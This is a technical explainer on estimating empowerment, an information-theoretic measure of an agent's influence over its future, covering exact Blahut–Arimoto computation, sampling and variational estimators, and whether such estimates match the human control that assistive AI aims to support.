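# Estimating empowerment in large environments, and whether the estimates track human control

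## What is empowerment, and what would it mean for an estimate to track human control?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent can influence its own future through its actions. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a person. Empowerment is measured in bits, and its value depends on the agent's situation. It is high where different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, and zero where the agent's actions make no difference. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005, as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents and as a hypothesis about animals. Researchers have since trained robots and language models to raise the empowerment of a person they assist. This approach depends on whether computers can estimate empowerment in environments of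 realistic size, and whether empowerment is related to the control that people want.

### States, actions and bits

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. The environment's dynamics determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick its actions.

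*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) explains its method with a toy scenario, adapted here. A person is in a hallway with four doors. Door A is too small to get through, door B opens onto one room, and doors C and D both open onto a second room. The person has four actions, one for each door, but only three possible results: still in the hallway, in the first room, or in the second.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a random quantity $X$ before anyone observes it: $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the person picks among the four doors with equal probability, they end up in the hallway a quarter of the time, in the first room a quarter of the time and in the second room half the time, so the entropy of where they end up is 1.5 bits.

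Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action $A$ and a resulting state $S$,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S),$$

where $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known. In the hallway no such uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is the full 1.5 bits. The calculation also runs backwards. The choice among four doors has two bits of entropy, and someone who finds the person in the second room still cannot tell whether they used C or D. That leaves half a bit of doubt on average, and the answer is again 1.5.

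Noise lowers the mutual information. Suppose the person uses only B and C, equally often, and a faulty partition sends them to the wrong room one time in ten. The room they end up in still has one bit of entropy, but 0.47 bits remain even when the action is known, so the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If the partition misdirected them half of the time, it would fall to zero, even though the person could still choose either door and end up in either room.

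All these figures depend on how often the person picks each door. Channel capacity removes that dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities achieves. In the four-door hallway, the capacity is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, reached when the person picks A a third of the time, B a third of the time, and either C or D the remaining third. The term comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender transmits signals to a receiver over a noisy line and the capacity depends only on the line.

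### The definition of 2005

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the environment as such a line, running from an agent's actuators to its own sensors. They wanted a utility function that would suit any species or machine. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and each gain can be described as a wider range of things the agent could do next. Othello players have a similar rule of thumb, which is to prefer positions with more available moves. But counting actions does not measure this range accurately because, as the companion paper *Empowerment* (2005) points out, many actions have the same result and one action can have several results.

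In the notation of later work, the empowerment of a state $s$ over a horizon of $n$ steps is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid s)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s).$$

Empowerment in state $s$ is the highest mutual information between a sequence of $n$ actions and the resulting state that any probability distribution over the sequences can achieve. This distribution, called the source distribution, is used only to probe the channel. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an agent which seeks out empowered states acts by a separate policy and never follows the source distribution. In this sense, empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

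The sequences are open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all $n$ actions at the start and does not observe again until the end. This simplification is convenient because each sequence then counts as a single action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, discuss the closed-loop alternative, in which later actions can respond to what the agent has observed along the way. Feedback can raise the empowerment value but never lower it, so for a person, who does respond to what they see, the open-loop figure may be too low but not too high.

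In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so $H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n)=0$ and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by choosing one action sequence for each state and giving each sequence the same probability. With $N$ reachable states, the maximum is $\log_2 N$. With noise, this formula no longer applies, and exact values require an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

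Klyubin and his co-authors illustrated the count with an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits, even though there are 3,125 sequences of five actions. An immovable box nearby cuts off some cells and lowers the value to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different positions.

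That last gain disappears if the agent has no sensor for the box, because the 2005 definition counts only influence that the agent can perceive through its sensors. The companion paper gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, you will never know that you have this control. Much of the later work replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does so explicitly, to capture an agent's true influence. Under this version, a person can score highly because of consequences they never notice.

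The modeller also chooses the horizon, and this choice can change how states rank. A room that leads to a staircase and a dead-end room may have similar empowerment over one step but very different empowerment over ten.

### Effective empowerment

Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states under the source distribution that maximises it, whether or not anyone would act that way. People's recorded behaviour rarely follows that distribution, so *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour.

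Someone who always takes door B has an effective empowerment of zero, because an observer already knows their action and learns nothing new about it from the result. Their empowerment is still 1.58 bits. For a given channel, the effective value cannot exceed the maximum.

The definitions also differ in their details. In the 2024 paper, the input is the person's current action alone, not a sequence, and the future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more probable. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later steps get. The 2024 paper sums the mutual information over the states that the person and assistant pass through, discounting later states, whereas Song and colleagues average it over the states visited. Figures in bits from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the papers use the same name for the quantity.

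### Why designers of assistants took it up

An assistant normally needs to know what the person wants, so it usually infers a goal, or a reward function, from the person's behaviour and then helps with that. Du and colleagues note that this can go wrong when people do not behave as the assistant's model predicts, or when the true goal is not among the candidates the assistant considers. In their scenario, a robot operates the four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers B.

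A robot that raises the person's empowerment needs no such inference. When every door is shut, the person's empowerment is zero. Opening B and C raises it to $\log_2 3$ bits, and opening A or D as well adds nothing, because A is too small and D leads to the same place as C. The person can now reach the room they want, even though the robot never learned which one it was. Du and colleagues were also concerned about autonomy. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them or move them aside, and their method favours clearing the path so that the person can still act for themselves.

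Salge and colleagues illustrate the everyday intuition behind empowerment by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Klyubin and colleagues put the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It describes an assistant that completes a person's text up to the next decision point, using the model's own uncertainty to locate that point, and presents empowerment as a training signal that can scale without human preference data.

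The approach still makes some assumptions about what people want. No goal appears in the formula, but somebody has to decide what counts as a different state. The 2005 companion paper gives the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which is one outcome if only the visible page matters and two if the hand's movement matters too. A designer who makes such choices for an assistant is deciding which differences in the world matter to a person.

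### Goal attainment and experienced control

"Control" can mean that people get what they set out to get. Goal attainment measures this as the probability that a person reaches a goal if they pursue it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that goals are central to this measure but absent from empowerment. Suppose the person in the hallway wants to reach the first room. A robot gives them one bit of empowerment whether it opens only door B or only door C, but they are certain to be able to reach the room through door B and cannot reach it through door C.

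Attainment also depends on the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues evaluate it under a model of how the person would actually pursue each goal, which may not be the best way. Someone who does not know where door B leads may fail to reach the first room even when the door is open, but their not knowing does not change the channel's capacity.

"Control" can also mean how much control people think they have, which psychologists have long distinguished from objective control. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms from the field, and one of her two basic distinctions was between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's actions and their consequences. The review *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* separates it into an immediate feeling of control, which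 accompanies a voluntary movement, and an explicit judgement made afterwards, which beliefs and context influence. Researchers obtain the judgement mainly from questionnaires and can measure the feeling only indirectly, according to *How aging shapes our sense of agency*. Here, experienced control means the control a person reports or judges they have.

There is no obvious reason for reports of a sense of agency to follow channel capacity. The sense of agency is a person's feeling that they brought about a particular outcome, whereas empowerment measures how many outcomes they could have brought about. For example, a person who walks through the only unlocked door in a corridor may feel entirely responsible for doing so.

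### Estimation error and conceptual mismatch

An estimate of empowerment can fail to track human control because of estimation error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. Song and colleagues measured something close to this error. They ran language-model agents in text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where effective empowerment can be computed directly, and compared the direct values with those from their learned estimator. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94, so the two sets of values ranked the states similarly. But the correlations would be just as high if every estimate were half the true value.

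An estimate of empowerment can also be perfectly accurate and still mislead, because the true value can differ from the human control it is meant to represent. This difference is called conceptual mismatch. Empowerment is measured in bits, while human control is often measured in probabilities or questionnaire scores, so in practice the test is whether the two rise and fall together. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which they do not. One robot policy lets a person flip seven switches that are irrelevant to all four of their possible goals, and blocks every goal. Another freezes the switches but leaves every goal reachable with certainty. Over three steps, the first policy scores 9 bits and the second about 3.7. Both are true values, not estimates, so better estimation would not change which policy scores higher. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a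 more ordinary example. It acknowledges that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, and that an assistant should not hinder people from having a child for that reason.

The gap between effective and maximum empowerment also counts as a conceptual mismatch when someone reads the effective value as a measure of what a person could do. The estimate may be accurate, but it is an estimate of a different quantity.

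If an assistant trained on estimated empowerment doesn't help people, the estimate may be inaccurate, or empowerment itself may not match human control. The first problem calls for a better estimator and the second for a different objective. Researchers can detect estimation error in environments small enough for the exact value to be known. They can detect a conceptual mismatch only by comparing the value with what people manage to achieve or what they say about their own control.

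## How is empowerment computed exactly?

In a small environment with known dynamics, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment to any desired accuracy. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published it in 1972 as a way to find the capacity of a communication channel, and it applies here because empowerment is a channel capacity. The computation is exact in a slightly loose sense, since the algorithm approaches the true value over many rounds and may never reach it, but after any round the user can calculate how large the remaining error could be.

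### The algorithm step by step

The calculation covers one starting state and one horizon. Each action sequence $a$ is a single input, and $P(s'\mid a)$ is the probability that it ends in state $s'$. These probabilities form the transition table, which has a row for each sequence and a column for each possible final state. The user starts with a guess at the source distribution, $p_0(a)$, usually with equal weights. No weight can start at zero, because the algorithm only multiplies weights and a zero would stay zero. Each round $k$ then has four steps.

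1. Average the rows of the table, using the current weights, to get the average outcome: $q_k(s') = \sum_a p_k(a)\,P(s'\mid a)$.
2. For each sequence, compute the divergence of its own results from that average: $D_k(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid a)\log_2 \frac{P(s'\mid a)}{q_k(s')}$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical.
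3. Multiply each weight by the exponential of its divergence, which is $2^{D_k(a)}$ when the divergence is in bits.
4. Divide the results by their total, $Z_k = \sum_a p_k(a)\,2^{D_k(a)}$, so that the new weights $p_{k+1}(a)$ sum to one. Then return to step 1.

The weighted average of the divergences, $\sum_a p_k(a) D_k(a)$, is the mutual information under the current weights. The algorithm therefore moves weight towards sequences whose results differ most from the average outcome. As a sequence gains weight, the average outcome shifts towards its results and its divergence shrinks, which stops any one sequence from getting all the weight.

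A small example has three actions and two outcomes, X and Y. Action 1 always gives X, action 2 always gives Y, and action 3 gives X or Y with equal probability. With equal weights, the average outcome distribution is half X and half Y. The distributions for actions 1 and 2 each diverge from this average by 1 bit, and the distribution for action 3 diverges by zero, so the mutual information is two thirds of a bit. Step 3 doubles the weights of actions 1 and 2 and leaves the weight of action 3 unchanged. After normalisation the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the mutual information is 0.8 bits.

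| Rounds completed | Weight of actions 1 and 2 (each) | Weight of action 3 | Mutual information (bits) | Lower bound on capacity | Upper bound on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.848 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 1 |

Action 3's weight relative to the others halves in every round, and the mutual information approaches the capacity of 1 bit. The capacity would be the same without action 3, because an agent that can already choose between X and Y gains no influence from also being able to toss a coin between them.

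The weights stop changing when every action still in use has the same divergence from the average outcome. Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020) give the full condition for optimal weights in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*. The weights are optimal if and only if all actions with positive weight have the same divergence and no unused action has a larger one. That shared divergence is the capacity. In the example, actions 1 and 2 both end with a divergence of 1 bit, while the unused action 3 has zero. If two actions in use had different divergences, the agent could raise the mutual information by shifting a little weight from the action with the lower divergence to the one with the higher.

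Keeping equal weights throughout takes less computation than reweighting, but it can underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but equal weights give only about 0.08 bits because the last action is chosen just 1% of the time. The problem grows with the horizon. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has two actions with distinct results, but many longer sequences lead into a state that it cannot leave. At five steps, equal weights give about 0.19 bits, while the true empowerment is still 1 bit.

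### When to stop

Two numbers from each round enclose the capacity $C$:

$$\log_2 Z_k \;\le\; C \;\le\; \max_a D_k(a).$$

The lower bound is the logarithm of the total in step 4. It holds because the new weights always carry at least that much information. In the first round of the example, the total is 5/3, whose logarithm is 0.737, and the new weights carry 0.8 bits.

The largest of the actions' divergences from $q$ is an upper bound on the capacity, even when $q$ is a poor guess at the average outcome. Under any source distribution, including the best one, the mutual information is at most the weighted average of these divergences, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. *Geometric Programming Duals of Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion* (Chiang and Boyd, 2004) uses the same min-max relationship to generate upper bounds by a separate optimisation.

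The iteration can stop once the gap between the bounds is small enough. In *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, Pinto and Ribeiro (2026) stop when the largest value of $\log_2(p_{k+1}(a)/p_k(a))$ falls below their error tolerance. By the update formula, this logarithm equals $D_k(a)-\log_2 Z_k$, so its largest value equals the gap. In the first round of the example, the weights of actions 1 and 2 grow by a factor of 1.2, and $\log_2 1.2$ is about 0.263, which matches the gap between the bounds of 0.737 and 1.

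Work on empowerment often uses a weaker stopping rule. Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate changes by less than a threshold between rounds, and *Object Empowerment* (Rasheed, 2026), a doctoral thesis on tool use, uses the same rule. A small change does not guarantee a small error. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the algorithm would stop at 0.889 bits in the example, which is 0.111 bits too low. The bounds use numbers that the algorithm has already produced, so there is little reason to omit them when the result will serve as a reference value.

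The difference matters most when convergence is slow. If the algorithm starts from equal weights over $m$ sequences, the error of the lower bound after $N$ rounds is at most $(\log_2 m - H(p^*))/N$, where $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the optimal source distribution. Convergence is usually much faster, with the error shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round. Nakagawa and colleagues traced the slow cases to actions that the optimal distribution does not use but whose divergence equals the capacity. The algorithm is slow to remove such an action because it is almost as informative as the ones that remain.

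These guarantees apply only to the value of the capacity. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no general stopping rule can certify that the weights of the source distribution are close to optimal. This matters little for empowerment, because the source distribution is used only to measure the capacity.

### Why the cost explodes

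The algorithm needs the whole transition table and works through all of it in each round. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) cites an established bound on the total work, which is the number of inputs times the number of outputs times the logarithm of the number of inputs, divided by the acceptable error. The paper also proves tighter bounds, but the size of the table remains the main obstacle.

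With $N_A$ actions and a horizon of $n$ steps there are $N_A^n$ sequences. The grid agent of 2005, with its five actions, has 3,125 sequences at five steps, 9.8 million at ten and about 95 trillion at twenty. At ten steps it can reach only 221 cells, but the table, with one entry per sequence and cell, has more than two billion entries. Each starting state needs its own table, and an agent has to compare several states to move towards higher empowerment.

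Faster hardware extends the horizon by a few steps. Pinto and Ribeiro ran the algorithm on graphics processors for a channel that deletes random bits from a message. They reached messages of 31 bits, or about 2.1 billion inputs, but at that length they covered only cases where at most 18 bits survive. The five-action agent has more than 2.1 billion possible action sequences at 14 steps. They also avoided storing the full table by rebuilding each probability from a smaller table for messages of half the length. This works because deletion treats every part of the message alike, a regularity that an arbitrary environment may not have.

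### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world the reweighting is unnecessary, because empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. If the one-step dynamics are known, a program can list the states reachable in one step, then the states reachable from those, and so on. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states rather than the number of sequences. Rasheed's thesis maps the empowerment of every cell in a deterministic, walled 10 × 10 grid, at horizons up to ten steps.

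When there are too many action sequences to check them all, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) samples sequences at random and counts the distinct states they reach. The paper uses this method for an agent that rearranges a three-dimensional world of blocks. The method can underestimate empowerment but not overestimate it, because the agent can reach every state counted. If a random sequence leads to a given state with probability $p$, then $m$ samples find that state with probability $1-(1-p)^m$.

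The error therefore depends on how evenly random sequences are spread over the reachable states. Salge and colleagues simulated worlds with ten reachable states. When all ten were equally likely, well under 50 samples gave a good estimate. When one state had a probability of 91 per cent and the other nine had 1 per cent each, their formula implies that 100 samples find between six and seven states on average. Sampling is most likely to miss states that can be reached only by a precise series of actions. In the open grid, only one of the 3,125 five-step sequences reaches the cell five steps due north, so a sample of 100 random sequences includes it about 3 per cent of the time.

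Counting reachable states does not work in noisy environments, because reaching a state once does not show that the agent can reach it at will. In the hallway with the faulty partition, the agent can reach two rooms, so counting them gives 1 bit instead of 0.53.

### The Monte Carlo method for continuous states

Positions, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a table cannot list every result. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* that the capacity of a continuous channel is unknown except in a few special cases. One of these is the linear Gaussian channel, in which the result is a fixed matrix times the action, plus noise that follows a bell curve.

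Jung and colleagues kept the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and approximated only step 2. Their actions are still discrete, but each action sequence leads to a probability density over continuous states, typically a Gaussian with its own mean and spread. The program draws a fixed number of random results for each sequence. For each result, it divides the density under that sequence by the density under the weighted mixture of all sequences, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. It averages these logarithms to estimate the sequence's divergence.

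To compute the mixture, the program has to score every sampled result under every sequence, so time per round and memory grow in proportion to the number of samples times the square of the number of sequences. Five actions and five steps give nearly ten million pairs of sequences, before counting samples. Jung and colleagues typically used horizons of three or five steps. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, called the approach brute force and judged that it takes too much computation for a robot to run while operating.

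Holding each action for several time steps lets the calculation look further ahead. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) applies this method to a cart balancing a pole, with three actions held for ten time steps each. This covers 30 time steps with only as many action sequences as a three-step calculation, but it ignores every sequence that changes action more often, so the true 30-step empowerment may be higher.

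The method also requires some noise. If a continuous system is deterministic and each action sequence ends in even a slightly different position, every sequence counts as distinct and every state has the maximum empowerment. In such cases, Jung and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise, which they interpret as the limited resolution of the agent's actuators or sensors. More noise lowers the empowerment values, so they partly depend on how much noise the modeller chooses to add.

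When the dynamics are unknown, they learn a model from observed transitions using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. To predict several steps ahead, they feed each average prediction back in as if it were certain. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the spread of final states, but consider the error negligible over such short horizons. Understating the spread makes action sequences look easier to tell apart than they are, which tends to inflate the empowerment estimate.

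### Exact values as a test

Small worlds with known transition tables are the natural place to test any other estimator. The bounds give the true value to within the gap between them, so if an estimate differs from the computed value by more than that gap, the estimate must be wrong. The comparison is also in bits, so it reveals errors of scale that a rank correlation misses.

The reference value has to be for the same quantity as the estimate, with the same states, horizon and noise. In the three-action example, an agent that picks its actions with equal probability has an effective empowerment of 0.667 bits and an empowerment of 1 bit. An estimator of effective empowerment that returns 0.667 bits is therefore exactly right. Checking it requires only the table and the agent's actual action probabilities, with no reweighting.

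An estimator that works in a small environment may fail in a large one. The samples it learns from may include every transition in a small grid many times, but they will miss most transitions in a large environment. Zhao and colleagues found that several earlier estimators reproduced the true pattern of empowerment in simple physical systems but not in more complicated ones. An exact value for comparison is usually unavailable in the environments where an estimator is most useful.

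The transition table can also be wrong. If an assistant's model of the hallway leaves out the faulty partition, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm will return 1 bit with no numerical error, but the person in the real hallway will have 0.53 bits. Even with a correct table, the test cannot detect a conceptual mismatch.

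## How do variational estimators work?

A variational estimator needs only examples of actions and the states that followed them, whereas the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every result of every action sequence. The estimator trains a decoder, usually a neural network, that receives the starting and resulting states and assigns a probability to each action that could have connected them. If the decoder guesses well, the resulting states must contain information about the actions, so its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information between actions and future states. Searching for the best source distribution extends this to a lower bound on empowerment.

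### The Barber–Agakov bound

Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, introduced the bound in 2003 for noisy communication channels in general. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, works through the derivation for actions and states. It starts from the backward form of mutual information, which compares the uncertainty about the action before and after someone sees the result:

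$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s) = H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a\mid s',s)\big].$$

Here $p(a\mid s',s)$ is the true posterior, the probability that the agent took action $a$, given that it started in $s$ and ended in $s'$. With a transition table, Bayes' rule gives this posterior. Without one it is unknown, and the decoder $q(a\mid s',s)$ takes its place. Since $\log p = \log q + \log (p/q)$, the substitution leaves a correction term:

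$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s',s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a\mid s',s)\,\|\,q(a\mid s',s)\big)\Big].$$

The correction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the decoder, averaged over results. It is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s',s)\big].$$

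The designer chooses the source distribution and so can calculate the entropy of the actions. The other term is an average over observed actions and results. Mohamed and Rezende point out that computing it doesn't require the transition probabilities, because the samples come from the environment.

Suppose the person in the hallway uses doors B and C equally often and the partition works properly. The room they end up in identifies the door, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the decoder gives the correct door a probability of 0.9 each time, the bound is $1 + \log_2 0.9$, or 0.848 bits. The missing 0.152 bits are the decoder's divergence from the true posterior, which gives the correct door a probability of 1.

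With the faulty partition, which misdirects the person one time in ten, the same decoder is exactly right, and the bound equals the true value of 0.53 bits. Overconfidence is then the worse error. A decoder that assigns probability 0.99 to the more likely door gives a bound of 0.32 bits, and one that assigns 0.9999 gives −0.33 bits. A negative estimate is still a valid lower bound, but it is useless because mutual information cannot be negative.

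The guarantee applies to the average over all possible results, so an average over a finite sample can exceed the true value, especially if the decoder was trained on the same sample.

A similar bound uses a forward model, which predicts the state from the action. Belikov considers this much harder in most environments. In a grid, only one action leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but the agent could move to any of four neighbours. A forward estimator also has to model how often each result occurs overall, and errors in modelling that frequency raise the estimate rather than lower it.

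### Learning the decoder and the source

In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende applied the bound to empowerment for agents that see their surroundings only as images. Their method alternates between improving the decoder and improving the source distribution.

The decoder learns from the agent's recent experience, which consists of a starting image, a sequence of actions and a final image. A convolutional network condenses each image into a state. Training raises the probability the decoder gives to the actions the agent took, which shrinks the divergence in the bound. The decoder predicts the sequence one action at a time, each from the previous action and the two states. For a five-step sequence with five possible actions at each step, it makes five choices among five options instead of one among 3,125.

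With the decoder fixed, the best source distribution has a simple form:

$$\omega^*(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\ln q(a\mid s',s)\big], \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a e^{\beta u(s,a)}.$$

The better the decoder can infer a sequence from its results, the more weight the sequence gets. The empowerment estimate is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

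When $\beta$ is 1 and the decoder is perfect, this is the Blahut–Arimoto update in another form. In effect, Mohamed and Rezende's method replaces the transition table with a learned decoder. In the earlier example, action 1 always gives X, action 2 always gives Y and action 3 gives either with equal probability. If the actions have equal weights, an observer who sees X should assign probability 2/3 to action 1 and 1/3 to action 3. The exponentials of the three scores are therefore 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing by their total of 5/3 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the logarithm of that total is 0.737 bits. The first round of the exact algorithm gave the same figures.

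The factor $\beta$ comes from a limit on the entropy of the source. Mohamed and Rezende added this limit because the optimisation can otherwise diverge. For example, if the source draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, the spread of that distribution can grow indefinitely. But $\beta$ also changes the scale of the estimate. If $N$ action sequences all lead to different states and the decoder is perfect, the method gives $(\ln N)/\beta$, which equals empowerment only when $\beta$ is 1.

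Computing $Z(s)$ directly would mean summing over every action sequence, which the method is supposed to avoid. Mohamed and Rezende instead train two more functions. One, $h(a\mid s)$, is a probability distribution over sequences that approximates the best source. The other, $\psi(s)$, is a single number for each state. Training minimises the squared difference between $\beta \ln q(a\mid s',s)$ and $\ln h(a\mid s) + \psi(s)$. The probabilities in $h$ must sum to one, so $\psi(s)$ has to account for the $\ln Z(s)$ term. After training, one evaluation of $\psi(s)$, divided by $\beta$, gives the empowerment estimate.

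The amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon and the number of actions, not exponentially with the horizon. This allowed Mohamed and Rezende to use worlds with moving objects, which have a huge number of possible states. Even a 20 × 20 black-and-white image has $2^{400}$ possible configurations. In one such world, lava flows through a maze, and an agent that picks the action with the highest expected empowerment at each step walls itself off with bricks. All their experiments used a horizon of five steps.

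### Two sources of underestimation

A variational estimate can fall short of empowerment because the decoder or the source is imperfect. Belikov writes the relationship as two inequalities. The estimate is at most the mutual information under the source in use, with equality when the decoder matches the true posterior. That mutual information is at most the empowerment, with equality when the source achieves the channel's capacity.

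The three-action example shows both shortfalls. Suppose the actions have equal weights and the decoder gives actions 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each after seeing X, and treats Y the same way. The estimate is then $\log_2 3 - 1$, or 0.585 bits. The mutual information under equal weights is 0.667 bits, so the decoder accounts for 0.082 bits of the shortfall. The empowerment is 1 bit, so the source accounts for the other 0.333 bits.

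The two errors can reinforce each other because the source learns from the decoder's scores. This decoder gives all three actions the same score, so the update leaves the source's weights equal and the source never improves. A decoder error that directly lowers the estimate by 0.082 bits can therefore keep it 0.415 bits too low. The estimate alone doesn't show whether it is too low or how much each error contributes.

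Some methods probe the channel with the agent's own policy instead of a separate source. In Belikov's version, the agent receives a reward of $\log q(a\mid s',s) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$ after each action, where $\pi$ is its policy. The average reward is a lower bound on effective empowerment, and it approaches empowerment only if the policy is the best source. A rise in this reward may mean that the agent has moved to a state where it has more influence, or that it is acting in a more varied and recognisable way in the same state.

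### Learning through a model of the dynamics

Mohamed and Rezende's method learns from the outcomes of sampled actions, but it cannot calculate how an outcome would have changed if the action had been slightly different. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues use a differentiable model of the environment to calculate how a small change in an action affects the predicted next state. If the equations of motion are not available, their method learns the model from recorded observations and control inputs.

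The source proposes an action, the model predicts the next state, and the decoder tries to recover the action. The score is $\ln q(u\mid z',z) - \ln \omega(u\mid z)$, where $u$ is the action, $z$ and $z'$ are the states before and after it, $q$ is the decoder, and $\omega$ is the source. The program backpropagates through this chain and adjusts the source and decoder together. If two actions lead to nearly the same state, the source can shift towards actions whose results are easier to tell apart. A wider spread of actions raises the entropy but makes each action harder to recover. According to Karl and colleagues, this balance removes the need for Mohamed and Rezende's separate entropy limit.

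A separate policy then steers the agent towards states with high estimated empowerment. Its planning horizon doesn't depend on the horizon used to calculate empowerment, so a designer can make the agent plan further ahead without estimating empowerment again.

The drawback is that the lower bound now applies to the modelled environment, so a model that omits the faulty partition can again overstate the person's influence. By contrast, the samples used by Mohamed and Rezende's decoder would include the misdirected trips.

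### Treating the dynamics as a Gaussian channel

Zhao and colleagues also learn a model, but choose one simple enough for its capacity to have a known formula. They considered variational bounds unstable in training and too demanding of data. In place of a decoder, they use the linear Gaussian channel, with a matrix $G(s)$ for each starting state, an action sequence $A$, a result $O$ and noise $\eta$:

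$$O = G(s)\,A + \eta.$$

Real dynamics rarely have this form, so the method learns a representation in which they approximately do. One pair of neural networks compresses observations into short vectors and reconstructs the observations from them, and another pair does the same for action sequences. Another network outputs the matrix $G$ for each starting state. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any difference between the final state's encoded vector and the vector predicted using $G$.

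The matrix describes how strongly the agent can push the future in each direction of this learned space. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits $G$ into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ If the noise has a variance of one, the capacity in bits is

$$C = \max_{p_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i p_i \le P}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\!\big(1+\sigma_i^2\,p_i\big),$$

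where $p_i$ is the power, or average squared size, of the actions in direction $i$, and $P$ is the total power available. Zhao and colleagues print the formula with $\sigma_i$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$, but noise with a variance of one requires the square.

The best division of power is $p_i = \max(w - 1/\sigma_i^2,\,0)$, with $w$ set so that the powers add up to $P$. Engineers call this water-filling because each $p_i$ is like the depth of water in one section of a tank, where the section's floor has height $1/\sigma_i^2$ and the water reaches level $w$. Weak directions have high floors, so they get less power and may get none.

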